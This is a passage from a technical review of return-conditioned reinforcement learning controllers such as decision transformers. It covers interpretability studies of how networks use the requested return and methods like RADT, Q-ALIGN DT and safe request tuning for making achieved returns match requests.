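This network was unusually easy to interpret, partly because Bloom removed layer normalisation and kept training long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably. The extra training was meant to let weight decay, a pressure towards small weights, favour a simple general solution. There was some evidence that the network performed well long before it became interpretable. If so, a typical decision transformer, which isn't trained to be interpretable, may never reach that stage.

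The short context may matter even more, because Bloom's network receives no past states or actions that could reveal which policy was acting. The return is therefore the only input that can distinguish failing agents from successful ones. A network given more history could use the same return value quite differently.

Another reader was surprised at how clearly the ablations separated the behaviours. Bloom was also surprised, and saw no strong reason to expect equally clear separation in larger models.

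### Swapping the request in MemoryDT

MemoryDT is closer to an ordinary decision transformer. It has three layers with eight heads each, vectors of length 256 and layer normalisation. Its context of 26 tokens covers nine time steps, and each step includes a return token with the same value.

Here Bloom used activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) classes it as a form of causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The network is run on two different inputs, one "clean" and one "corrupted". A third run repeats one of these with a single internal signal copied from the other, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates.

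*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* measures the result by how far the patch restores the clean preference between turning left and turning right:

$$\text{restored share} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}} ,$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two logits. A share of 1 means that the patched signal accounts for the whole effect of the changed input, and 0 means that it accounts for none of it.

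Bloom first changed the object at the start of the corridor from a key to a ball. This moved the logit difference from −0.066, almost an even choice, to −8.275, a near-certain right turn. Patching showed clearly that information about the object went directly from the token for the first observation to the token for the latest one, from which the network predicts the action.

The results were much less clear when the request changed. When Bloom changed all the return tokens together, the logit difference went from −0.066 to −5.096, so the request had a large effect on the choice. Patching the feed-forward output of layer 1 restored 0.87 of the clean preference, bringing the logit difference to about −0.72, while patching that of layer 2 restored nothing. Bloom found this "weird" and suspected a mistake, adding that such interventions put the network in states that never occurred in training.

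The two results may be compatible. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the final logits depend on the sum, so a contribution from layer 1 can reach the action without passing through layer 2's feed-forward layer. If Bloom replaced only what each feed-forward layer adds, the numbers could mean that layer 1 writes most of the request's effect and layer 2 adds nothing further to it. If Bloom replaced the whole stream after each layer, the two results would be very hard to reconcile.

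The labels on the two runs also seem to be swapped. The post gives the request as 0 in the undecided run and 0.90 in the decisive one. But it also says that in this layout MemoryDT hesitates at about 0.9 and strongly prefers the ball, on the right, at 0. The test with the starting object also suggests a swap. Once that object is a ball, a right turn leads to the matching object, which is what a request of 0.90 should produce and a request of 0 should not. Exchanging the labels would resolve both conflicts and leave the 0.87 unchanged.

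Bloom also reports that changing the requested return from 0.90 to 0 altered attention in one head of the first layer. The state tokens still attended mainly to the first observation, but the later return and action tokens began to attend to one particular return token. The request evidently affects where information flows, though this result doesn't establish whether the new pattern matters for the action.

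The follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, has much stronger evidence about the starting object than about the request. It identifies a direction in the network's input vectors that separates keys from balls wherever the agent sees them. It then predicts that adding two decoy objects of the opposite kind to the first observation would make MemoryDT act as if the starting object had changed. In most cases the decoys had 80 to 90 per cent of the effect of a real change, and they also worked on a second network trained on the same recordings. Changing the signal along that direction by hand had nearly the same effect as the decoys.

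The experiments used requests of 0 and 0.892. The network usually turned in opposite directions at the two requests, and reversing the signal for the starting object usually reversed the turn at both. The network must therefore combine the request with the information about the objects somewhere after its input layer. The follow-up leaves how it does so to future work, but mentions unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT detects separate ranges of requests, which would resemble the three-way switch in the one-layer network.

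### Research since 2023

No circuit, probing or steering study of a return-conditioned controller seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *DT-Circuits* (Sadhumitha S., 2026), software that offers attribution, patching and several other methods for decision transformers. Its documentation covers how to run them but includes no findings about how a network uses the return.

In *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024), Moodley, Thambi and colleagues remarked that researchers had fewer tools for decision transformers than for language models. They plotted attention in a decision transformer that plays scenarios from a first-person shooter. Several heads focused on key moments, such as a state in which the agent fired at an enemy, and these states seemed to influence later attacks. The patterns they describe concern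 states and actions, and the team did not test them by intervening on the network.

Work on other kinds of agent has moved faster. It often uses sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal signals as a small number of active features. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for features that match concepts such as the shape or bucket an agent selected. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) finds features in robot policies that track events such as a gripper closing on a bowl.

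*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) examined the language model Llama as it solved reinforcement learning tasks described in its input. Some of Llama's features correlated with estimates of future reward and with the errors in those estimates. Switching off a single error feature impaired Llama's performance and made its choices less like those of a standard learning algorithm. However, these features track rewards the model has inferred, not a return that a user requested.

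### Reading a subgoal and controlling it

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (December 2025) combined probing with intervention to study subgoals, a method that would also work well for studying the request. They trained networks to predict the actions of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. One task was a gridworld and the other used a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the agent's current destination, or subgoal, so the networks had to infer it from the agent's movements.

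Kobayashi and colleagues first looked for the subgoal inside the gridworld network. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the subgoal from the internal vector at one layer. Its predictions improved as the agent's movements revealed more about its destination. The predictions also improved from the early layers to the middle of the network and remained good up to the last layer.

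A successful probe means only that the information is present. To find out whether it could control behaviour, Kobayashi and colleagues built a small controller for each subgoal $g$, a matrix $U^{(g)}$ that changes the internal vector $e$ at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e .$$

They trained these matrices on recordings with known subgoals and left the original network unchanged. They then switched the matrices on one after another in the order a new task required. Both the gridworld and robot networks completed a high proportion of tasks that combined the subgoals in new orders and were longer than any in training.

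The probe could read the subgoal from the middle layers through to the last, but the controllers worked best in the middle layers, so probe accuracy alone did not identify the best layer for control. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers are already converting the subgoal into individual movements. A researcher who found the subgoal in the last layer and tried to change it there would have had much less success, and might have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use it.

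Training the controllers could have added abilities that the network lacked on its own, but a further experiment makes this less likely. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a second network to generate the controllers without any subgoal labels, and it learned to switch between them at almost exactly the moments when the agents changed destination. When they trained both networks together from the start, this pattern disappeared, and the second network usually switched only once, at the beginning. The division into subgoals therefore seems to come from the network that had already learned to predict actions.

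A probe alone would establish even less about a requested return, because the request is an input and the probe could simply read it from the return token. Probing the state token would be more useful, because the network has to combine the request with the situation there. The researcher would then change the signal at that token and run complete episodes to see whether the achieved return changed accordingly. Kobayashi and colleagues tested their controllers on whole tasks in this way, whereas the MemoryDT patching experiment measured a single choice between left and right.

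## How can a controller be made to follow the request?

Researchers have tried to improve tracking without first finding the circuit that carries the request. Some change how the return enters the network to give it a shorter path to the action. Others add a term to the training loss that compares the controller's actions under different requests. One can also leave the trained network unchanged, measure the return each request produces, and use those measurements to choose the request.

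### A separate pathway for the return

RADT, by Tanaka and colleagues, splits the decision transformer's input into one sequence of returns-to-go and another of states and actions. Each block first applies ordinary self-attention to the states and actions alone, then uses two further modules to bring in the returns.

The Sequence Return Aligner is an attention step whose queries come from the state and action tokens, and whose keys and values come only from the return tokens. For a state or action token with vector $x_i$, it produces a weighted average of return vectors, $c_i$, and adds it to the token:

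$$x_i' = x_i + (1+\lambda_i)\otimes c_i, \qquad \lambda_i = W[c_i;\,x_i] + b .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The learned weights $W$ and $b$ start at zero, so the module begins by adding $c_i$. During training it learns how much each entry should count.

The Stepwise Return Aligner uses no attention. Two small networks turn the return-to-go of the same time step into a scale $\gamma_t$ and a shift $\beta_t$, which the module applies to the normalised token:

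$$x' = (1+\gamma_t)\otimes \text{LayerNorm}(x) + \beta_t .$$

Suppose one feature of a state has a normalised value of 0.5. If a return-to-go of 3,000 gives a scale of 0.6 and a shift of 0.2, the feature becomes $(1 + 0.6) \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0$. If a return-to-go of 1,000 gives a scale of −0.4 and a shift of −0.1, it becomes $(1 - 0.4) \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.2$. The later layers therefore receive different values for the same state. RADT applies this module after every attention step and feed-forward layer.

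The scale and shift also start at zero, and training can leave them there. RADT makes the return easier for the network to use, but it trains with the same action-prediction loss as the decision transformer, so it adds no penalty for ignoring the return.

On a scale where the lowest request is 0 and the highest is 100, the decision transformer's mean absolute error averages 19.5 over twelve robot datasets, and RADT's averages 10.8. Over four Atari games, the decision transformer averages 67.2 and RADT 21.0. In their results section, Tanaka and colleagues report reductions of 44.6 per cent for the robots and 65.5 per cent for Atari, which roughly fit these averages. Their introduction gives reductions of 54.9 and 34.4 per cent, but those figures appear to be the share of the error that remained. Qbert accounts for over three-quarters of the Atari improvement. Without it, the error still roughly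 halves, from 28.2 to 14.4.

On the robots, the stepwise module did most of the work, as the previous ablations showed. On Atari, the sequence module was at least as useful:

| Reduction in error compared with the decision transformer | Breakout | Pong | Qbert | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise module only | 39% | 9% | 76% | 5% |
| Sequence module only | 43% | 41% | 76% | 19% |
| Both | 45% | 49% | 78% | 51% |

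Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the delay between actions and rewards in Atari games, which makes a longer series of returns more informative. The learned weighting $\lambda$ also helped, increasing the sequence module's reduction in error on the medium-replay data for ant from 26 per cent to 58 per cent.

RADT took 28 per cent longer to train than the decision transformer. It also remained inaccurate on the medium data for ant and halfcheetah, with errors of 26.3 and 36.3. Tanaka and colleagues attribute these errors to the extremely uneven distribution of returns in those recordings, and a better pathway can't supply the missing examples.

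### Removing the past returns

Decoupled DT, by Wang and colleagues, keeps the return tokens out of the transformer and conditions on the return in an even simpler way. A single linear layer turns the latest return-to-go into a scale and a shift, which the network applies to the transformer's final vector just before outputting an action. This is close to using RADT's stepwise module only once.

Wang and colleagues prove that a controller with access to the past observations and actions needs only the latest return-to-go. Earlier returns-to-go add only the rewards already received, so they have to show that those rewards are redundant. Their proof uses the belief state, which is the probability of each possible state of the environment given the observations and actions so far. In the standard theory of partly hidden environments, the belief state contains everything in the history that an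 optimal decision needs, and the formula for updating it does not use rewards.

The proof depends heavily on that updating formula. Suppose a prize stays behind one of two doors, and opening a door gives a reward but changes nothing visible. The first reward shows which door to keep opening, but a belief state that ignores rewards would not include this information. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover such problems. The assumption is reasonable in the D4RL robot tasks because the state already contains what the controller needs.

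The network's input shrinks from three tokens per step to two, which cuts the computation for attention to about four-ninths of what it was. The average score over the nine D4RL datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6. The score on hopper medium rose from 68.3 to 99.4, which accounts for 45 per cent of the total gain. Blocking attention to the old returns on its own hardly changed the scores, so the new way of applying the latest return seems to matter more than removing the others. A more elaborate version with two layers did worse, scoring 90.3 on hopper medium.

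*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* generalises the design as SlimDT, which also removes the return tokens but can combine the returns with the states either before or after the transformer. It can do this by attaching a vector representing each return to the state, by scaling and shifting the states based on the returns, or by applying attention between the whole series of returns and the whole series of states.

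Its argument for keeping past returns relies on the Adroit results described earlier, where attention over the whole series did best. The headline average of 53.1 on those tasks uses the best of eight attention variants for each dataset, so it overstates what any single variant achieved.

SlimDT did not converge when the states supplied the queries and the returns supplied both the keys and values, which is how RADT's sequence module works. SlimDT attributes this to returns carrying too little information to serve as keys and values. But in SlimDT's equations, the attention output replaces the state vector, so an average of return vectors would have to carry everything about the state. RADT keeps the state vector and adds the attention output to it, which may be why the same arrangement works there.

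No published work measures how closely Decoupled DT or SlimDT tracks the requested return. Both papers report the scores their controllers reached when asked for a high return. SlimDT used one fixed request per task, such as 12,000 on halfcheetah and 30,000 on the hammer task. Its scores on the nine running-robot datasets match Decoupled DT's exactly, including the standard errors, and mostly the same people wrote both papers, so those scores are not an independent replication.

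These designs may track requests better, because SlimDT's simplest version resembles DT-Concat, the variant by Nguyen and colleagues that joined each return to its state and followed requests more closely. But DT-Concat did badly on requests above the returns in the data, while Decoupled DT and SlimDT score well at very high requests. Testing them across a range of requests is the only way to tell whether their achieved returns rise more steeply with the request or their policies are simply better.

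### Penalising actions in the wrong order

Q-ALIGN DT, by Yang and Zhang, gives training a direct reason to respond to the return. It adds a comparison to each training step:

1. The network predicts the actions in a recorded segment from the true returns-to-go.
2. The program draws a random number $\delta$, adds it to every return-to-go in the segment, and has the network predict the actions again.
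3. A critic rates both actions in each state.
4. If the action for the lower request has the higher rating, the network incurs a penalty.

With $a$ for the original action and $a^\delta$ for the action under the changed request, the penalty is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} |Q(s,a^\delta)-Q(s,a)| & \text{if } \operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\,\big(Q(s,a^\delta)-Q(s,a)\big) < 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

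The total loss is the usual prediction error, here for states as well as actions, plus $\lambda$ times the sum of these penalties.

For example, suppose the true return-to-go is 2,000 and $\delta$ is 8,000. The critic rates the original action 210 and the action for a return of 10,000 only 204. Because the higher request gets the lower rating, the penalty is $|204-210| = 6$, which adds 1.8 to the loss when $\lambda = 0.3$. Training treats the 210 as fixed, so it can reduce the penalty only by changing the action for the higher request in the direction that raises its rating.

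The penalty would be zero whether the higher request's action had a rating of 211 or 300, because the size of the difference matters only when the order is wrong.

A controller that ignores the request would incur no penalty, so the prediction error has to rule it out. If the recordings contain actions in similar states that the critic rates 180, 200 and 230, a network that reproduces each one when given its return must vary its actions with the request. To avoid penalties, its action for a very high request must then have a rating of at least 230.

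The random changes are large, with a standard deviation of 10,000 on hopper and walker2d and 15,000 on halfcheetah, although the hopper expert earns only about 3,234. On hopper, about 4 per cent of them change the return-to-go by less than 500. Training therefore mostly compares a recorded return with a request far outside the data, and rarely two ordinary requests, such as 1,000 and 1,500. On halfcheetah medium, the score was 43.3 with a standard deviation of 500, 66.7 with 1,000 and 64.7 with 50,000.

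### Training the critic on raised requests

A critic that learns only from the recordings estimates the value of continuing as the recorded policy did. Yang and Zhang argue that such a critic holds the controller back, because it can penalise attempts to do better than the recordings. They therefore keep training the critic alongside the controller, with the target

$$y = r + 0.99\; Q\big(s',\ \pi(s',\ \hat R' + \Delta)\big).$$

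Here $s'$ and $\hat R'$ are the next state and return-to-go, and $\Delta$ is a fixed positive amount, between 500 and 10,000 for the running robots. The critic learns to estimate the value of taking an action and then continuing with a raised request. In practice, the program trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to limit overestimation.

On halfcheetah medium, a larger $\Delta$ generally improved the score but slightly worsened tracking. Tracking also worsened as $\Delta$ approached zero, mostly at low requests. Yang and Zhang suggest that a critic tied to the recorded behaviour gives weak and noisy guidance for these requests, because episodes can earn a low return in many different ways.

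### Three theorems and their assumptions

The first theorem counts the policies available to a network. With one state, three actions and three possible requests, there are $3^3 = 27$ ways to assign an action to each request. Only 10 of them never move to a lower-rated action as the request rises, including three that assign the same action to every request. The theorem extends this count to any finite number of states, actions and requests.

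Yang and Zhang combine it with a result by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, in which the upper limit on the shortfall grows with

$$\left(\frac{\log |\Pi|}{N}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of available policies and $N$ is the amount of data. Fewer policies therefore mean a lower limit. The fourth root makes the effect modest: with 100 actions and 100 requests, enforcing the order lowers this factor by about 26 per cent. The result also keeps the earlier assumptions about support and near-determinism, and it requires the remaining policies to include a good one. If the critic ranks the actions wrongly, the restriction may exclude the policies that the user needs.

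According to the second theorem, as the request grows without limit, the controller chooses the action that the critic rates highest. The proof assumes that the critic is fixed, that the recordings contain every action in every state, and that the network reproduces them. It also counts wrongly ordered pairs instead of using the actual penalty. Under those conditions, the controller sensibly responds to an impossibly high request by doing the best it can, but it takes the same actions for any two such requests.

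By the third theorem, the critic converges to something close to the value of the recorded behaviour when $\Delta = 0$, and to the value of the best policy that uses only recorded actions when $\Delta$ is large enough. The proof assumes exact updates, which neural networks do not provide. None of the three theorems shows that the achieved return equals the request.

### Why maximising the critic's rating flattens the curve

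QT, one of the two critic-driven methods that tracked worse than a constant controller in the earlier comparison, also uses a critic and a prediction loss. For a recorded action $a$ and request $z$, it minimises

$$\|\pi(s,z)-a\|^2 - \eta\, Q\big(s,\pi(s,z)\big).$$

The second term rewards a high rating whatever the request is. Suppose the action is a single number, the recordings show 0 for a low return and 1 for a high one, and the critic's rating is $-(a-1)^2$, which is highest at 1. The best compromise for a recorded action $a$ is then

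$$\pi = \frac{a+\eta}{1+\eta} .$$

With $\eta = 4$, the action for the low return moves from 0 to 0.8, while the action for the high return stays at 1. The difference shrinks by four-fifths, so a user who requests the low return gets nearly the best behaviour.

Q-ALIGN DT's penalty would not change the original actions, because 1 already has a higher rating than 0. Yang and Zhang also tested a symmetric version that rewards the network for widening the gap even when the order is right. With this version, the score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on hopper medium and from 95.1 to 14.3 on walker2d medium. They think it pushes actions into regions where the critic is unreliable.

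### Which parts of Q-ALIGN DT improve tracking

Q-ALIGN DT also changes the network. It applies a small convolution to the queries, keys and values, mixing each one with the five before it in the sequence. This may help information from the return tokens spread. The next table shows the effect of each change separately. It uses the same error measure as the 2026 comparison, in which a constant controller scores at least 28.9.

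| Version | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 20.3 | 25.3 | 18.5 | 21.4 |
| With convolution | 18.1 | 20.3 | 19.4 | 19.3 |
| With ordering penalty | 13.4 | 14.2 | 10.7 | 12.8 |
| With both | 11.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| With both, but no critic updates after pretraining | 24.5 | 28.0 | 16.9 | 23.1 |

The penalty causes most of the improvement, and the convolution helps more with the penalty than without it. In the last row, where the critic stops learning early, the full method tracks the request slightly worse on average than the plain decision transformer, and on the medium data it is barely better than a constant. The low-request collapses described earlier caused most of this drop in performance.

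The method seems less sensitive to other choices, although Yang and Zhang report only their effect on the score. On halfcheetah medium, the score was 42.8 without the penalty, 61.7 with $\lambda = 1$ and between 64 and 69 for every tested value from 3 to 100. Squaring the penalty made little difference. Q-ALIGN DT took about 6 hours 20 minutes to train, compared with 4 hours 35 minutes for the decision transformer.

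### Ordering according to the critic

The method trains the controller to follow the critic's ranking of actions, which may differ from their ranking by the returns they lead to. Yang and Zhang answer that the method needs only a roughly correct ranking, not accurate values. When they added random noise to the critic used for training targets, the score on walker2d medium fell only from 95.1 to 90.7 at the highest noise level.

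That experiment is only limited reassurance. Random noise tends to average out over many training steps, whereas a critic that consistently overrates one kind of action would push the controller the same way every time. The experiment also measured scores rather than tracking. The version with the fixed critic tracked poorly, and it is a better guide to what a systematic error can do.

AntMaze is harder for the critic because reward arrives only at the goal. Yang and Zhang measured the rank correlation between the critic's ratings and the returns that followed, where 1 means the two orders agree perfectly. It was 0.94 on hopper medium but 0.36 and 0.26 on two AntMaze datasets. On the second AntMaze dataset, Q-ALIGN DT scored 73.2, below Decision ConvFormer's 78.5 and QT's 83.7. Yang and Zhang acknowledge that the method's guidance is much weaker when rewards are sparse.

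Even with a perfect critic, ordering single actions correctly would not guarantee that whole episodes are ordered correctly. The critic rates each action as if the controller will continue with a raised request, but a controller given a low request will keep acting on the low one. Different requests also lead the robot into different states, so a higher request might not produce a higher total even if its action has the better rating in every state.

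The penalty can't ensure calibration either, because it never compares the achieved return with the request. The critic's values are also on a different scale from the requested return, because the critic discounts future rewards. A robot that receives a reward of 3 per step for 1,000 steps has a return of 3,000, but the critic's value at the start would be about 300.

The prediction loss has to set the scale of the return signal, since it pairs recorded actions with the returns that followed them. This apparently works well when the recordings cover the requested returns, as on halfcheetah medium-expert, where Q-ALIGN DT's error was 1.2 points. On a new task, the scale can be wrong. When Yang and Zhang used the controller to hold a target speed, they had to find suitable requests by trial and error.

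### Tuning the request after training

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) turns that kind of search into a systematic method. The goal is to maximise total reward while keeping the average total safety cost, such as a penalty for going too fast, below a limit $b$. The method uses a constrained decision transformer, which takes a requested reward and a requested cost and subtracts the reward and cost received at each step of the episode.

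Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS) leaves the trained network unchanged and searches for a pair of reward and cost requests that works better than the obvious one, which is the highest reward in the data and a cost equal to the limit. In the PLS experiments, the obvious pair sometimes produced too much cost and sometimes needlessly cautious behaviour.

PLS models the map from requests to outcomes with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown curve. From a few measured points, it predicts the outcome at every other point and gives a standard deviation for each prediction, on the assumption that similar requests have similar outcomes. Their first theorem justifies this choice. For a pair of requests $z$ and the corresponding pair of average outcomes $J(z)$, it states that, apart from a small bias and terms that vanish faster,

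$$J(z) - z \approx \frac{H^2}{\sqrt n}\,F(z),$$

where $H$ is the episode length, $n$ is the number of recorded episodes and $F$ is a random curve drawn from a Gaussian process with an average of zero.

This result allows continuous rewards and covers outcomes that are too high as well as too low, whereas the limit by Brandfonbrener and colleagues covers only shortfalls. Quadrupling the number of recordings should halve the random part of the gap. However, the assumptions are demanding. Transitions must be nearly deterministic, the recordings must cover the requested pair, nearby returns must be about equally common, and the network must be able to represent the ideal controller closely. The recorded policy must also have reacted to past rewards or costs only through the states and actions, which the redundancy argument for Decoupled DT requires too.

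### How the search stays within the safety limit

PLS starts from requests that the user knows to be safe. It runs the controller for 20 episodes with one pair of requests, records the average reward and cost, and updates the model. It then tests another pair only if the model's upper estimate of the cost is below the limit. That estimate is

$$\mu(z) + \alpha\,\sigma(z), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{2\log\frac{|\mathcal Z|\,j^2\pi^2}{6\,\Delta_f}} ,$$

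where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the predicted cost and its standard deviation, $|\mathcal Z|$ is the number of candidate pairs, $j$ is the number of the current test, and $\Delta_f$ is the probability of failure that the user accepts. (The $\pi$ here is the number 3.14, not a policy.)

On the tenth test, with 100 candidates and a failure probability of 5 per cent, $\alpha$ is about 5. If the limit is 20 and the model predicts a cost of 12 with a standard deviation of 1, the upper estimate is $12 + 5 \times 1 = 17$, so PLS may test that pair. With a standard deviation of 2, the upper estimate is 22, so PLS must first gather more data from other pairs.

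The search initially favours uncertain pairs of requests that could enlarge the safe region. Once the remaining uncertainty is small, PLS switches to pairs that may earn the most reward. Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\Delta_f$, the expected cost stays within the limit at every test. They also prove that the search finds a nearly optimal pair among those it can safely reach. They acknowledge that even the best pair for a given network may produce a policy far from the best possible one.

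The guarantee covers average cost, so a single episode can exceed the limit. It also requires a correct statistical model, a known bound on how quickly the cost can change as the request changes, and a safe starting point. Wachi and colleagues consider the need for a safe starting point mild, because a user can begin with small requests. But a controller may not respond to a small request with a small cost.

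Unlike the theory, the experiments set the bound on the rate of change to zero. Read literally, the rule for enlarging the safe region would then accept every candidate as soon as one was safe, so the program presumably used the separate upper estimate for each candidate. Wachi and colleagues note that a few unsafe runs can occur in practice.

### Results with tuned requests

Wachi and colleagues tested nine simulated robot tasks, each with cost limits of 20 and 40. With the usual requests, the controller exceeded the limit in three of the eighteen cases. The table shows those three and one case where the requests were too cautious. In the table, rewards run from 0 for the worst recorded episode to 1 for the best, and a cost of 1 is exactly at the limit.

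| Task and limit | Usual request: reward | Usual request: cost | Tuned request: reward | Tuned request: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle, 20 | 0.47 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Drone-Circle, 20 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Ant-Run, 40 | 0.72 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Hopper-Velocity, 20 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

The network design and training settings were the same for both kinds of request, so the improvement is good evidence that the controllers were already capable of safer or better behaviour. Of the seven methods, only PLS kept its average cost within the limit in all eighteen cases. Some of its averages were close to the limit, and each case had only five runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.44, so individual runs may have exceeded it.

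These experiments looked for the best safe outcome, not for a way to match a requested return, but the same measurements could be used for calibration. If a controller earns 40 when asked for 20 and 60 when asked for 70, a user who wants 50 could ask for 45 and adjust the request after a few episodes.

### From sensitivity to calibration

| Approach | Sensitivity | Ordering | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
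| RADT | Gives the return a direct path, which training may leave unused | No term in the loss enforces it | No term enforces it, but measured error fell by about 45% on robots |
| Decoupled DT and SlimDT | Give the return a similar path | No published test | No published test |
| Q-ALIGN DT | Encourages it through the prediction loss and the penalty together | Penalises violations, as judged by the critic | No term enforces it, but mean error was the lowest in the 2026 comparison |
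| Tuned requests | Cannot add any | Does not require it | Can correct average outcomes within the controller's range |

Tuning the request comes closest to securing calibration because it uses real episodes, which neither a new pathway nor a critic's rating can replace. It works even if the achieved return doesn't rise with the requested return, as long as some request produces the wanted average. However, someone must run the controller many times and repeat the measurements when the environment changes.

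Tuning the request can't help when the curve of achieved against requested return is flat. A decision transformer trained on halfcheetah medium earns nearly the same return whatever the user requests, so no request will make it run at half speed. RADT or Q-ALIGN DT would first have to widen the range of returns the controller can produce. If the curve also rose smoothly and steadily, tuning would need only a few measurements, because the rest of the curve could be predicted from them.

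## Do other conditioning signals track behaviour better?

Hindsight labelling can use any fact about a recorded episode, not only its return. The label can be the place the robot reached, the safety cost it accumulated, or a judgement that an action was better than usual. At run time, the user gives the controller a label of the same kind as an instruction.

| Signal | Example instruction | What counts as meeting it |
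|---|---|---|
| Return | 3,000 | An average total reward of 3,000 |
| Goal state | A position in a maze | The robot gets there |
| Relative return | More than 100 | A return above 100 |
| Cost limit | 20 | A total cost of at most 20 |
| Advantage | "Positive" | Actions that turn out better than the recorded average |

### Goal states

The goal version of RvS picks a state from later in the same recording and treats it as the robot's goal. Emmons and colleagues compared this version with the reward version on the AntMaze mazes and Kitchen, two groups of tasks where reward depends on reaching goals. In Kitchen, a robot arm completes several chores, such as opening a microwave.

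| Average D4RL score | AntMaze | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, no instruction | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| RvS with a reward request | 25.6 | 1.0 |
| RvS with a goal | 53.5 | 54.0 |

Emmons and colleagues suggest that a goal helps because it carries spatial information. But setting a goal requires the user to know what earns reward, while requesting a return does not. The Kitchen result is weak evidence for goals, since cloning did almost as well with no instruction. The reward-conditioned version's performance collapsed there, perhaps because the requested score was 110, above the expert's 100.

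These scores use one goal per task, so they can't show whether a different goal produces different behaviour. Five other tasks test this by drawing a new goal at random for each episode. After training only on random actions, RvS reached 95.8 per cent of goals when moving a door, 81.8 per cent when pushing an object, 63.0 per cent in a four-room maze, 54.7 per cent in Lunar Lander and 14.8 per cent when turning a valve with a claw. A controller that ignored the goal would reach it only when it happened to lie where the controller always went.

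A goal is also easy to check, because the robot's final position shows whether an episode succeeded. But luck can still affect the outcome, and Štrupl and colleagues proved, for goal commands, that upside-down reinforcement learning can settle below the optimum.

### "More than" and "less than"

In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) added a third part to the usual command of a return and a horizon that tells the controller whether to earn less than the stated return, exactly that return, or more. A user can ask for an improvement on the previous episode by entering its return with "more".

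Training compares pairs of recorded episodes. If one earned 3 and another earned 5, the second is an example of "more than 3" and the first is an example of "less than 5". (The rule as printed in the paper seems to attach the command to the wrong episode's action, but the results fit this version.)

In a task with six levers, where lever $i$ always pays $i$, the controller learned to follow requests for exactly, less than or more than a given amount. When asked for exactly 4, it nearly always pulled lever 4. When asked for less than 4, it mostly pulled lever 3, although levers 1 and 2 would also have satisfied the request. When asked for more than a given amount, it favoured lever 6, whatever the amount. Ashley and colleagues suspect that the controller preferred the highest valid lever because it trained on its most recent 100 episodes, which increasingly had high returns.

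A controller that ignored the command and always pulled the same lever would do worse than this, but it would still satisfy exactly five of the ten achievable inequalities ("more than" 1 to 5 and "less than" 2 to 6), whichever lever it pulled. Testing only "more than" commands would be misleading, because always pulling lever 6 satisfies all of them.

On CartPole, the average return for "exactly" commands roughly matched the request, with a slight shortfall at the high end. Returns for "less than" were far below the stated value, and returns for "more than" were only slightly above it. Because an inequality applies to each episode, many episodes could fail a "more than" command even when the average is just above the stated value. The share of episodes that satisfy the inequality would be a better measure than the average return.

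### Limits on accumulated cost

The constrained decision transformer that Wachi and colleagues used takes a cost limit as well as a requested return. A user who enters a limit of 20 wants a cost of at most 20. But hindsight labelling marks each recording with the exact cost it incurred, such as 12, so the network learns to treat the number as a target rather than an upper limit.

Meeting a limit is therefore weak evidence that the controller responded to it. For example, the hopper controller with untuned requests used only 12 per cent of its limit, and a robot that barely moved would meet every limit. To test whether the controller responds to the limit, one would have to raise it while holding the requested return fixed and see whether the cost rises.

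The requested return and cost can also conflict. The recordings may include episodes with high returns and episodes with low costs but none with both, so the requested pair can fall outside the data even when each value is common on its own. Wachi and colleagues addressed some of these problems by tuning the pair after training.

### Advantage labels on real robots

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the recorded policy's average behaviour in the same state:

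$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s) .$$

Here $V(s)$ is the average return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ there. Requesting high advantage means asking the controller to do better than usual from its current state, without specifying a total return.

The most prominent use is in robots from the company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Their training method, RECAP, builds on an earlier proposal by Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) to use advantages as an input, but reduces the advantage to two values:

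1. People mark each episode as a success or a failure. Every step costs 1, and a failure adds a large penalty, so the return of a successful episode is minus the number of steps it took.
2. A separate network learns to predict the return-to-go from the images and the instruction. This prediction serves as $V$.
3. For each recorded action, the program adds the rewards over the next 50 steps, which last one second, to the change in $V$ over the same period.
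4. If the total exceeds a threshold for the task, the robot model's input includes the text "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it includes "Advantage: negative".

Suppose $V$ rises from −400 to −330 in one second, or 50 steps. The reward over those steps totals −50, so the estimated advantage is $-50 + (-330) - (-400) = 20$. It is positive because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps.

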